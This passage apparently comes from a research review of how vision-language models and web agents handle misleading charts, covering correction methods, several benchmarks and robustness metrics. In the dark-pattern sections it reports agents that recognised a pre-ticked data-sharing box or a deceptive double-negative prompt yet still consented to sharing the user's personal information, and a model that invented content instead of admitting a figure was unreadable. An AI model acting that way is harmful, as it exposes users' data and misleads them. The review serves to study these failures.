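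Some correct answers did not depend on the chart. Tonglet and colleagues found 22 questions about real charts that someone could answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. This may be one reason the models did better on real misleading charts (34.7%) than on charts from CALVI (24%) or CHARTOM (22%), which use invented data.

### Six methods

For the corrections, Tonglet and colleagues used three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, all of which had scored below the random baseline on the misleading charts. Four of the methods keep the original chart and add text to the prompt:

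1. **Warning.** The researchers add a statement that the chart has a design flaw, with a definition of the flaw. For a truncated axis, the definition includes the fact that it exaggerates the difference between bars.
2. **Axes.** The VLM first lists the axis labels and tick values, and the researchers add this list to the prompt.
3. **Table.** The VLM first extracts the data as a table, which the researchers add to the prompt.
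4. **Axes and table.** The prompt includes both.

The other two methods take the original chart away:

5. **Table alone.** The VLM extracts the table, and Qwen2.5-7B, a model that reads only text, answers the question from it.
6. **Redrawn chart.** The VLM extracts the table, Qwen2.5-7B writes code to plot it with Matplotlib, and the VLM answers from the new chart. If the code fails, or if the chart is a map, the VLM answers from the original.

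The table shows how each method changed accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The first number in each cell is for misleading charts and the second for clean ones.

| Method | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | +0.7 / +2.4 | +4.9 / −0.8 | +0.7 / 0.0 |
| Axes | −0.7 / 0.0 | +3.5 / −4.9 | 0.0 / −0.8 |
| Table | +5.6 / +1.6 | −3.5 / −9.7 | +2.1 / −6.5 |
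| Axes and table | +5.6 / −0.8 | −0.7 / −7.3 | +1.4 / −2.5 |
| Table alone | +19.6 / −7.3 | +15.4 / −8.9 | +20.3 / −4.9 |
| Redrawn chart | +9.8 / −2.4 | +14.7 / −3.3 | +2.1 / −4.9 |

None of the four methods that kept the original chart improved accuracy on misleading charts by a statistically significant amount. Answering from the table alone significantly improved accuracy for all three models, and redrawing the chart did so for two. However, answering from the table alone also significantly lowered accuracy on clean charts for two models, while the losses from redrawing were not significant.

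### Why the warnings did so little

With the warning, Qwen2VL and InternVL2.5 each had a net gain of one correct answer out of 143 questions, or 0.7 points, although the warning is about as strong a cue as a prompt can give. Tonglet and colleagues chose each warning using the chart's labelled flaw, so the models did not have to detect anything. They point out that a real system would need a detector to choose the warning and would probably do worse.

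Warning these three models about the distortion was not enough. But the prompt also told them to give only the final answer, so they had no room to work out how a truncated axis affected the two bars in question. When Tonglet and colleagues let the models reason step by step, without a warning, InternVL2.5's accuracy on misleading charts rose by more than ten points. The researchers did not combine the warning with step-by-step reasoning, or report how a stronger model such as GPT-5 mini responds to a warning. Other researchers have tried warnings on web agents that act on misleading charts.

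The axes method failed in a similar way, even though the models had extracted the information themselves. Tonglet and colleagues checked 30 misleading charts by hand. InternVL2.5 listed the axes correctly for 25 of them but answered 18 of those 25 questions wrongly. Ovis1.6 listed 23 correctly and answered 17 of those wrongly. The list could not help with some of these charts because their distortions, such as 3D effects, were unrelated to the axes. A model can also copy out tick values without noticing that they mislead. Still, the models probably made at least some of their errors with the relevant fact in the prompt.

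The extracted tables were similarly ineffective when the model could still see the original chart. Ovis1.6 scored 21.0% when given both its own table and the misleading chart, and 39.2% when given a chart redrawn from such a table. The same VLM answered in both cases, so the image must have made much of the difference. Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the image than on the table. However, Mahbub and colleagues added structured descriptions alongside the image, and these helped most of the models they tested, perhaps because those models were newer or because the descriptions included the direction of the axes.

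The result for the table alone is less clear, because the method also has a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the question, and that model may reason better than some of the VLMs. With tables extracted by ChartGemma, a small model specialised in charts, accuracy rose by 27.3 points on misleading charts and by 23.4 points on clean ones, where there was no distortion to remove. With GPT-5 mini, which reasons better than Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on clean ones. Asking each VLM to answer from its own table without the image would separate the effect of removing the image from the effect of changing the model.

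### One chart through the table method

One CALVI chart shows a country's GDP per capita on a vertical axis with unevenly spaced tick values. The model has to say whether GDP grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. The extracted table includes these values:

| Year | GDP per capita |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $10,000 |
| 2003 | $25,000 |
| 2005 | $31,000 |
| 2008 | $38,000 |

GDP grew by $15,000 in the first period and by $7,000 in the second, so the statement is true. The uneven axis no longer matters, because the table contains no heights or slopes. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered "false" from this table, so the error came from its reasoning, not the extraction. Of the six methods, only the redrawn chart led to the right answer.

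An extraction error would occur one step earlier. If the VLM treated the ticks as evenly spaced, it would write the distorted growth into the table, and Qwen2.5-7B could not check the table against the chart.

This happened with a CHARTOM chart of two series, labelled Tomainia and Bacteria. In the table InternVL2.5 extracted from the clean version, Tomainia falls from 4,000 to 3,300 and Bacteria stays at 2,500. The misleading version has a separate axis for each series. InternVL2.5 read both lines against the left axis through 2021, then switched to the right axis for 2022. In the resulting table, Bacteria overtakes Tomainia in 2020 and leads by 3,700 to 3,500 in 2021, although the clean chart shows it well behind throughout. Someone who used this table to check which was higher in 2021 would get the wrong answer from data that looks objective.

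Each of the three models extracted identical tables from both versions of a chart in only four of the 56 CHARTOM pairs. How often InternVL2.5 extracted a correct table from a misleading chart depended heavily on how the chart was distorted.

| Distortion | Correct tables |
|---|---|
| Bars or slices that contradict their printed values | 85.7% |
| Truncated axis | 81.0% |
| Uneven tick intervals | 50.0% |
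| Inverted axis | 15.4% |
| 3D effects | 8.3% |
| Dual axes | 0% |

A model can still line up the top of a bar with a tick on a truncated axis, and putting the values in a table then removes the visual exaggeration. On an inverted axis, a model that can't tell which way the values run will usually extract the wrong numbers for the table. The table method therefore works best when the values are still fairly easy to read from the chart. It can't help with cherry-picking, because the omitted data are missing from the table too.

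Redrawing depends on the same extraction. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, each model's table led to a correct chart with correct values in only 11 to 13 cases. Matplotlib's default settings also leave some distortions in place. They start the axis at zero for bar charts but fit it to the data for line charts, so a redrawn line chart can be truncated again.

Higher accuracy with these methods doesn't always mean better chart reading. In another check of 30 charts, Tonglet and colleagues found that five of the 12 correct answers based on Qwen2VL's tables came from faulty tables, as did six of the 14 based on Ovis1.6's. In these cases, the correct option was typically that the chart did not give enough information, and Qwen2.5-7B chose it because the table had gaps or errors.

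One suggestion is to use a detector to select the charts that need correcting and leave the others unchanged. The detector would have to raise fewer false alarms than those tested on Misviz.

### Misleading ChartQA: separating misled answers from other errors

Accuracy alone does not show how many of these wrong answers were the ones the misleading charts suggest. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark that measures this. It has 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 distortions and ten chart types, and it is the source of the images that Seto and colleagues used to test detection.

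Visualisation experts wrote example questions for 60 combinations of a distortion and a chart type. For each question, they marked the correct option and the one that the distortion suggests. GPT-4o then produced variations by changing the data, labels, colours and layout in each chart's code while keeping the distortion. It also wrote a new question for each variation. A second GPT-4o module checked whether each question still fitted the distortion and returned those that didn't for revision. The experts reviewed the results, and 20 doctoral students checked them again.

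A typical question has four options, so random guessing would give the correct answer about 25% of the time, the misled answer 25% of the time and some other wrong answer 49% of the time. If a model's errors are unrelated to the distortion, about a third of them should be misled answers. The published version covers 24 models, according to its abstract, but the results below come from an earlier version, in which Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 605 of the questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

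| Model | Correct | Misled answer | Other error | Misled share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 47.95% | 31.96% | 20.09% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.04% | 29.48% | 29.48% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 34.91% | 38.44% | 26.65% | 59% |
| o1 | 34.39% | 35.57% | 30.04% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.16% | 29.54% | 36.30% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.05% | 25.47% | 43.48% | 37% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar accuracy but made different errors. GPT-4o often chose the answer that the chart's distortion suggested, while Gemini's errors were spread almost at random across the wrong options. A method that removes distortions might therefore help GPT-4o more.

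Reversed axes and scales again had the clearest effect. Averaged across the models, 67% of answers matched the misleading reading of the chart, 24% were correct and 9% were wrong in another way. For cherry-picking, 52% matched the misleading reading. However, the benchmark has no undistorted versions of its charts, so models may have chosen some of these answers for reasons unrelated to the distortion.

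### Asking the model to mark the distortion first

Chen and colleagues also tested a method in which the model looks for distortions before it answers. The model first receives the chart without the question, checks it against a list of common faults, and returns the coordinates of any suspicious areas with explanations. A script then draws boxes around those areas. Next, the model receives the question, the original chart, the marked chart and its own explanations. The prompt presents the marks only as a reference, because they may be wrong.

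Unlike the warning that Tonglet and colleagues tested, this method depends on the model's own detection and lets the model reason before answering. It raised o1's accuracy from 34.4% to 42.7%, GPT-4o's from 34.9% to 39.1% and InternVL2.5-78B's from 48.0% to 48.8%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any marking raised o1 to 38.1% and GPT-4o to 36.7%, so the marking accounts for only part of their gains.

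Higher accuracy did not always mean that the distortions had less effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 38.3%, but its share of misled answers also rose, from 29.5% to 35.9%, while its other errors fell. Step-by-step reasoning alone produced nearly the same increase in misled answers. Claude may have read the charts more carefully and then given the answers that their misleading design implied.

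Chen and colleagues examined the method's failures and found that the models had marked the wrong area in more than half of the cases. When the models marked the right area and explained it, they still answered a third of the questions wrongly. This is one of the few published figures for how often models find a distortion but still answer incorrectly. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of cases or which models they came from. They describe the sample as failures, but it must have included some successes, because two thirds of the correctly marked cases ended in a right answer.

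If the rate holds more widely, models answer much more accurately when they find the distortion, though they still make mistakes. A model that correctly identifies the distortion in 40% of the charts and answers two thirds of the questions about those charts correctly has answered about 27% of all questions correctly. To reach 40% accuracy overall, it would need to answer only about 22% of the remaining questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Some of that difference could arise because charts with obvious distortions are also easier to read.

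### ChartCynics: checking the picture against the numbers

*Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system called ChartCynics. One part of the system inspects the chart's structure for distortions, enlarging the title, legend and axes. It doesn't see the question, so the question can't influence what it finds. It then writes a diagnosis, such as that the axis starts at 15,000, and an instruction, such as to ignore the bar heights and read the tick values.

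Another part uses text-recognition software to extract the printed words and numbers. The system treats values printed on bars or points as reliable. When a chart has only axis ticks, the system relies more on the diagnosis.

A third part, the summarizer, settles conflicts between the two in five steps. It restates the instruction from the diagnosis, matches the extracted numbers to the question, names the type of distortion, checks whether the evidence is sufficient, and explains why the misled answer is wrong. Unlike a warning alone, the diagnosis in this system comes with a procedure for using it.

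ChartCynics can run on existing models without training, but Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to serve as its summarizer. They first fine-tuned it on 5,238 examples of reasoning written by a larger model that had access to the true data and the misled answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and learned from how their rewards compared. A correct answer earned 1 point and the misled answer lost 2, with smaller rewards for sound reasoning and accurate numbers.

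The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 305 test questions from Misleading ChartQA, including the two picture-replacing methods from Tonglet and colleagues.

| Version | Correct | Misled answer | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (main results) | 45.57% | 40.00% | 14.43% |
| Model alone (component tests) | 52.13% | 27.21% | 20.66% |
| Redrawn chart | 44.26% | 35.41% | 20.33% |
| Table alone | 49.18% | 29.51% | 21.31% |
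| Model with enlarged parts of the chart | 57.38% | 27.21% | 15.41% |
| Extracted text without the image | 46.89% | 30.16% | 22.95% |
| ChartCynics, untrained | 60.66% | 24.26% | 15.08% |
| ChartCynics, fine-tuned | 68.52% | 15.08% | 16.39% |
| ChartCynics, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning | 74.43% | 11.15% | 14.42% |

Zhang and colleagues report a total gain of about 29 points. The untrained system adds 15, fine-tuning eight and reinforcement learning six. But in their tests of the separate components, the same model alone scores 52.13%, and the untrained system adds only 8.5 points to that. Training adds nearly 14 points in either case.

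Enlarging parts of the chart reduced other errors but left the rate of misled answers unchanged at 27.21%. Training more than halved the misled answers and hardly changed the other errors. Compared with the main results for the model alone, the table method cut misled answers by about ten points but added seven points of other errors, as one would expect if extraction removes some distortions and introduces mistakes of its own.

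The untrained system also helped stronger models. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 70.49% to 81.31%, and its share of misled answers fell from 19.34% to 9.51%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their trained eight-billion-parameter model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it does so only when Gemini runs without ChartCynics.

The training examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and both were built from the same small set of expert examples, so the trained model had an advantage on that test. But what it learned also helped on 110 misleading charts from other sources, where the untrained system raised accuracy from 35.45% to 47.47% and training raised it further to 64.55%.

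The trained version of ChartCynics may have learned to avoid the answer that a chart's design suggests. Every training chart was misleading, and choosing that answer drew the heaviest penalty. On a clean chart, however, that answer is usually correct. Zhang and colleagues tested 122 clean charts, on which ChartCynics scored 94.26% and ChartMoE, a model specialised in charts, scored 88.52%. But they used the untrained version of ChartCynics and did not report how its underlying model scored alone, so the results do not show whether the system or its training lowers accuracy on clean charts.

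## MisVisAgentBench: web agents that act on misleading charts

A web agent is a VLM that operates a browser for a user, reading pages, following links and filling in forms. If it misreads a chart, the user may see only the action that followed. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often misleading charts lead agents to the wrong action. Its benchmark, MisVisAgentBench, has 140 pairs of web tasks. The two tasks in a pair have the same pages, instructions and options, and differ only in the chart. Each task is in effect a data question that the agent answers by submitting a form.

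### From the dashboard to the form

Most of the charts come from the 2025 paper by Mahbub and colleagues and from Misleading ChartQA. Li and colleagues started with 508 misleading charts, kept the 243 that could support a realistic decision, and had 140 left after four visualisation researchers reviewed them. They made a clean version of each chart and had a language model write the web pages around it.

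An agent starts on an overview page with the instructions, opens a dashboard with the chart, chooses a decision from a menu on a form, and submits the form. In one task, it has to find the largest source of urban water supply and send that source's record for further review. In the misleading bar chart, surface water is labeled 41.2% and groundwater 29.8%, but the groundwater bar is taller.

Every form offers an expected action, which the data support (here, choosing surface water), and a misled action, which the distortion suggests (here, choosing groundwater). There is also an irrelevant action, which the form accepts but which doesn't settle the question. Scoring depends only on what the agent submits, and an agent that runs out of steps before submitting anything has timed out.

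The largest group of tasks, 34 of the 140, uses misleading annotations, meaning text on the chart that the plotted values contradict or don't support. In one task, the title suggests that cases are falling while the line rises from about 1,000 to 2,900. Eight of the thirteen agents took the misled action. Another 26 tasks use cherry-picking, 19 use inverted or reversed scales, 14 use dual axes, and 12 use truncated or overextended axes. Li and colleagues don't break down their results by distortion, so we can't tell whether inverted axes, which caused the largest errors in VisDeception, also misdirect agents most often.

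Li and colleagues say only that they made the clean charts by removing the misleading design and preserving everything else. They don't explain how they did this for cherry-picked charts. If some clean charts contain data that the misleading ones lack, agents may do better on the clean charts partly because those charts give them more information.

Some tasks also come close to being detection questions. In one, the chart shows a rising trend at sentinel sites, a limited set of places chosen for monitoring. A misled agent would escalate the matter for the whole system, but the expected action is to request a review of the broader population. To choose correctly for the right reason, an agent has to notice that the chart doesn't support a conclusion about the whole system. Having the broader review on the menu is also a hint.

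### Results for thirteen agents

Li and colleagues tested thirteen models, giving each one screenshots and a text summary of every page. Nothing in the standard prompt suggests that a chart may be misleading. On average, the agents completed 77.4% of the tasks with clean charts and 43.2% with misleading ones.

In the table, "lost" tasks are those an agent solved with the clean chart but failed with the misleading one. The last two columns are explained below.

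| Model | Solved, clean (of 140) | Solved, misleading (of 140) | Drop (points) | Lost | Conditional failure rate | Paired robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 119 | 76 | 30.7 | 48 | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 117 | 72 | 32.1 | 48 | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 63 | 15.7 | 37 | 43.5% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 103 | 68 | 25.0 | 45 | 43.7% | 41.4% |
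| Gemini 3 Pro | 116 | 68 | 34.3 | 52 | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 62 | 27.1 | 47 | 47.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 107 | 59 | 34.3 | 51 | 47.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 122 | 63 | 42.1 | 59 | 48.4% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95 | 58 | 26.4 | 47 | 49.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 109 | 55 | 38.6 | 56 | 51.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 52 | 42.9 | 62 | 55.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 117 | 51 | 47.1 | 69 | 59.0% | 34.3% |
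| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 107 | 40 | 47.9 | 68 | 63.6% | 27.9% |

Of the 689 tasks the agents lost, they took the misled action in 616 (89%), chose an irrelevant action in 25 and timed out in 48. Li and colleagues conclude that misleading charts redirect agents rather than merely confuse them. This is probably right, although the menus may exaggerate the pattern. If agents can easily rule out the irrelevant action, nearly every wrong choice will be the misled one, whatever caused the error. The wrong actions agents took with clean charts would show how much this matters, but Li and colleagues publish the breakdown only for the lost tasks.

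The agents usually took few extra steps before going wrong. Li and colleagues emphasise that misleading charts led to extra steps and more switching between options, but the average increase was only 0.2 steps. Agents took at least two more steps with the misleading chart in just 94 of the 1,820 pairs of runs. In at least 595 of the 689 lost tasks, therefore, the agent took at most one extra step. The standard prompt may have discouraged checking, because it includes an instruction not to switch back and forth between pages once the agent has enough information from the chart.

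GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test, and misleading charts made them fail the smallest shares of the tasks they could otherwise do. But GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on misleading charts, and Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6. The paper appeared in October 2026, and no one seems to have published results for newer models yet.

### Why the drop in success misleads

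If one compares only the drop in success, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like the most robust agent by a wide margin. Its success fell by 15.7 points, about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's 32.1. But Haiku solved only 85 tasks with clean charts, so it had fewer to lose. The conditional failure rate takes this into account:

conditional failure rate = tasks lost / tasks solved with the clean chart

Haiku lost 37 of its 85 tasks, or 43.5%, and Sol lost 48 of its 117, or 41.0%. With so few tasks, a difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the misleading charts affected the two agents about equally.

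Haiku's drop is also small because it solved 15 tasks with the misleading chart that it had failed with the clean one. Sol did this on only three tasks. The drop combines losses and gains:

Haiku: (37 − 15) / 140 = 15.7 points

Sol: (48 − 3) / 140 = 32.1 points

The thirteen agents had 67 such gains in total. The distortions are unlikely to have helped in most of these cases, so many of the gains probably came from chance variation between runs. Some of the losses must then be due to chance too, because an agent that guessed correctly with the clean chart might have failed on another attempt. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. Running each clean task twice would show how many tasks an agent loses when the chart stays the same.

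The main measure in the paper is paired robust accuracy, the share of all tasks that an agent solves with both charts:

paired robust accuracy = tasks solved with both charts / all tasks

Paired robust accuracy equals the success rate on clean charts multiplied by one minus the conditional failure rate. An agent can therefore score badly because it can't do the tasks or because the charts mislead it. Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each solved 48 tasks with both the clean and the misleading chart, and so scored 34.3%. GPT-5.5 did much better than Haiku with clean charts, but it failed 59% of the tasks it had solved when the charts were misleading. Haiku ranks first of the thirteen agents by the drop in success rate, third by the conditional failure rate and joint tenth by paired robust accuracy.

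Someone choosing an agent for office work might care most about paired robust accuracy, since the agent has to get the task right whatever the chart looks like. The conditional failure rate is better for judging how strongly distortions affect a model, but it is based on different tasks for each agent. Haiku's 85 tasks may be easier than Sol's 117, so it would be fairer to compare the two only on tasks that both solved with the clean chart.

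The conditional failure rate also includes timeouts. Opus 4.7 failed 48.4% of its tasks and Sol 41.0%, but ten of Opus's 59 failures and three of Sol's 48 were timeouts. If only misled actions are counted, the rate is 38.5% for both.

An agent's success on tasks with clean charts had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of those tasks it still solved when the charts were misleading.

### A general warning

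Li and colleagues then warned six of the agents that the dashboard might contain a misleading visualisation, without naming the distortion. They told the agents to check the axes, scales, labels and values before acting, and not to rely on what stands out visually.

With a warning, the six agents' average success on misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. They averaged 76.4% on clean charts without a warning, so the warning closed only about an eighth of the gap. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, while several others hardly changed or got worse. The published averages match the averages for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the test seems not to have included the two agents with the lowest conditional failure rates.

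The agents received the warning only with misleading charts, so its effect on clean ones is unknown. A suspicious agent might reject a sound chart or ask for an unnecessary review, as VLMs often call clean charts misleading when asked to look for faults. If the warning lowered success on clean charts by five points, a user who mostly encounters clean charts would be better off without it.

Warnings have had similarly limited effects on agents facing dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for an expensive delivery option. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks that contained dark patterns. The agents solved almost all the control tasks, which used the same pages without the dark patterns. Adding definitions and examples of dark patterns to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid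 them, made the patterns 12% less effective on average. A second model that examined each page and pointed out the deceptive element reduced their effectiveness by 28.6%.

Pointing out the particular trick therefore helped more than describing possible tricks in general. The same might be true of charts, but knowing about a dark pattern often leaves an agent with less work to do than knowing about a chart distortion. An agent that knows a button is deceptive may only have to leave it alone, while one that knows an axis is inverted still has to read the line correctly. Cuvin and colleagues also found smaller improvements on dark patterns that take several steps to get around. In the tests by Tonglet and colleagues, naming the distortion barely helped small models answer questions about charts. No one has yet given MisVisAgentBench agents a warning that names the distortion.

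### A written checking procedure

In a separate test, Li and colleagues used CUGA, an existing system for running web agents, with GPT-5.4 as its model. They wrote a seven-step procedure for checking charts. The agent has to identify the comparison the task requires, inspect the axes, units and labels, and base its choice on printed numbers where there are any, even if they conflict with the chart's appearance. Following the procedure would lead to the right choice in the water-supply task.

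CUGA attempted every task with and without the procedure, for both the clean and the misleading chart, making 560 runs.

| Charts | Solved without the procedure | Solved with it | Recoveries | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 57 of 140 | 60 of 140 | 20 | 17 |
| Clean | 112 of 140 | 116 of 140 | 10 | 6 |

A recovery is a task that the agent failed without the procedure and solved with it, and a regression is the reverse. On misleading charts, 37 results changed, with a nearly even split of 20 to 17 between the two. McNemar's test uses only the changed results and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if recoveries and regressions were equally likely. That probability is about 74% (p = 0.74), so the test gives no evidence that the procedure helped.

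It doesn't show that the procedure was useless either. With 37 changed results, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of about eleven. That range includes the 4.8-point gain from the general warning, so the two results are compatible. The procedure did no visible harm on clean charts, while the test of the warning can't show whether the warning did.

Li and colleagues added the procedure to the task description, and they note that this doesn't mean the agent followed every instruction. In one pair of runs, CUGA made the same seven browser actions with and without the procedure, but chose Firefox, the misleading answer, without it and Edge, the correct answer, with it. The actions don't show whether the procedure changed the answer, and with 17 regressions elsewhere, the improvement could have been luck.

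The CUGA runs also give a rough idea of how much chance affected the main results. Of the 112 clean tasks that CUGA solved without the procedure, it failed six (5%) on a second try with the procedure. In the main test, GPT-5.4 failed 55% of the tasks it had solved with clean charts when the charts were made misleading. The comparison isn't exact, because one test changed the instructions and the other changed the chart, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

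Results on misleading charts were much less stable. CUGA solved 57 misleading tasks without the procedure but failed 17 of them (30%) with it. A single run may therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular misleading chart will fool an agent. Cuvin and colleagues had each agent attempt every task ten times, which makes it possible to distinguish an agent that always falls for a trick from one that does so half the time.

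### What the agents had noticed

Li and colleagues never ask the agents whether a chart is misleading. The prompts in their appendices cover writing the web pages, running the agents, the general warning and the checking procedure, but none contains a detection question. So the study shows how warnings affect what agents do, but it can't show how often an agent had recognised the distortion before taking the misled action.

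In its run on the water-supply task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, as it left the dashboard for the form, that the labels did not match the heights of the bars and that it would trust the numbers. It next selected groundwater, giving the reason "Groundwater's bar is tallest". It then listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, wrote that the selection had to change, and chose surface water. It selected surface water twice more, then submitted the form and passed.

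The model had described the distortion before it chose the misled option. If it had submitted the form at that point, it would clearly have identified a distortion and acted on it anyway. The benchmark records the run only as a success. In the main text, Li and colleagues start their account with the wrong selection, and the earlier remark appears only in the appendix. They chose this run and three others after seeing the results, and all four ended in success, so these cases don't show how often agents correct themselves. They also caution that the text accompanying an action may not reveal the reasoning behind it.

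*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) looked at such text more systematically. It tested six agents on sixteen tasks, each with one dark pattern, and recorded separately whether the agent avoided the trick and whether its stated reasons identified the trick as deceptive. No agent recognised more than six of the sixteen, and most recognised three or four, though they avoided many more. GPT-4o, for instance, got past an emotionally manipulative design by picking the first item with a reasonable price, and its reasons did not mention the manipulation.

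An agent could likewise solve the water-supply task from the printed numbers alone, so the 43.2% success rate on misleading charts does not measure how often agents detect distortions.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, agents also noticed dark patterns without avoiding them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Claude saw a duplicate item in its shopping basket and went ahead with the purchase. The researchers attribute this to agents putting their task ahead of protecting the user, especially when protection takes an extra step. That explanation fits the ticked box better than it fits a chart, because choosing surface water takes no more steps than choosing groundwater.

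An example from Cuvin and colleagues is closer to a misread chart. A website asked whether the user opposed *not* allowing it to share personal information. The agent recognised the double negative as deceptive, worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", and stated that it did not want to allow sharing. It still answered "yes", which allowed the sharing.

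## Why recognising a distortion may not correct the answer

Gemini 2.5 Flash described an axis as inverted and still read the line on it backwards. It may have recognised the distortion and failed to use that information, but a model can also do well on detection questions and badly on data questions for several other reasons. The table sets out five explanations, using the chart with bars of 100 and 115 and an axis that starts at 90.

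| Explanation | What the model does | Effect of naming the distortion before the data question | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked axis | Inspects the axis for a detection question but not for a data question | Large improvement | Misled answers that never mention the axis |
| Unused information | Registers that the axis starts at 90 but compares the bar heights anyway | Little improvement | Misled answers that do mention the axis |
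| Misread values | Allows for the axis but reads 115 as 105 | Little improvement | Similar errors on the clean chart |
| General suspicion | Calls this chart misleading, as it does most charts | Possibly a large improvement, because it had not found the distortion | Many false alarms, and wrong or vague descriptions of the fault |
| Ambiguous question | Says the right-hand value is "much larger" because the bar looks much larger | Little improvement | A correct answer to "By what percentage?" |

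### The model may not check the axis

A question about a trend doesn't specifically require a model to check which way the axis runs, so the model may not check. In the 2025 test by Mahbub and colleagues, the open-weight models' answers never mentioned an inverted axis when the models were asked only a data question. Most models also improved when they had to describe the chart first. Both results fit this explanation.

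When Li and colleagues warned six web agents, the warning removed on average only about an eighth of the difference in performance between misleading and clean charts. It should have removed most of the difference if unchecked axes caused most of the errors. GPT-5.5 improved far more than average. It had solved most of the tasks with clean charts, so it was capable of them and had probably not been checking the misleading charts carefully.

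The agents that hardly improved may have checked the chart and found nothing, or found the distortion and not acted on it. Giving them only a general warning doesn't show which happened. The first is plausible, since GPT-5 detected only 11% of inverted axes in the test by Lalai and colleagues, even with a definition in the prompt.

The task also appears to affect what a model reports about a figure. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred parts of scientific figures so that the missing text could not be worked out from the rest. They asked eight models to describe the figures and, separately, to answer questions about the blurred parts. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem in 23% of its descriptions but in only 8% of its answers to direct questions, where it usually invented something instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem more often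 in direct answers (71%) than in descriptions (59%).

Oamen and colleagues suggest that direct questions lead some models to give a definite answer, but concede that they can't separate this effect from limits in the models' visual perception. A blurred label also differs from a distorted axis, because the model can't recover the missing information by examining the image more closely. Still, GPT-5.2's results show that a model may report less about a figure's faults when answering a specific question, and Gemini's show that not every model does.

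The question can also contain an error. Oamen and colleagues asked models questions that included a value 20–30% away from the true one. A model scored 1 point for rejecting the false value, half a point for hedging and none for accepting it. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.75 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.91. Someone who had misread an inverted axis might make a similar mistake and ask a model how far GDP had fallen when it had risen. VisDeception uses neutral questions about the trend, so it doesn't test whether a user's mistake makes the model's errors worse.

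### The model may have the information and not use it

The most direct evidence that VLMs fail to use visual information comes from photographs. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects. For example, when a model called a red traffic light green, they checked whether its internal representation of the image contained evidence for "red".

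Both models divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer of the language model. The patches come before the question in the input, so their representations depend only on the image. At each layer, Veikherman and colleagues converted the representations of the patches showing the object into a ranking of words and checked whether "red" ranked above the other colours. A simple classifier used the results from all the layers to decide whether evidence for "red" was present. Another classifier tested whether the model had located the object.

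By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the classifiers, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the objects and measured how often the classifiers still detected evidence. They assumed that the classifiers' false-positive rate was no higher than this, which gave lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

They then increased the models' attention to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference supports the idea that the models had information they were not using. But about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained, even with attention directed to the right place. Veikherman and colleagues also cite Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that information easily recovered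 from the part of a VLM that processes images may still not affect its answers.

The same thing may happen with charts, but this is only a conjecture. The colour of a traffic light is a property of one region, whereas the direction of an axis depends on the order of several numbers, so a model may represent the axis direction less clearly. A classifier may also find information inside a model that the model couldn't report in answer to any question. Such internal evidence is therefore weaker than a written statement, such as Flash's statement that the axis is inverted.

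A model may represent a chart's axis correctly but use that information only when asked whether the chart is misleading. If so, the unchecked-axis and unused-information explanations may describe the same failure, and a warning should help. If the model still gives the misled answer after writing down the distortion, the problem lies in a later step.

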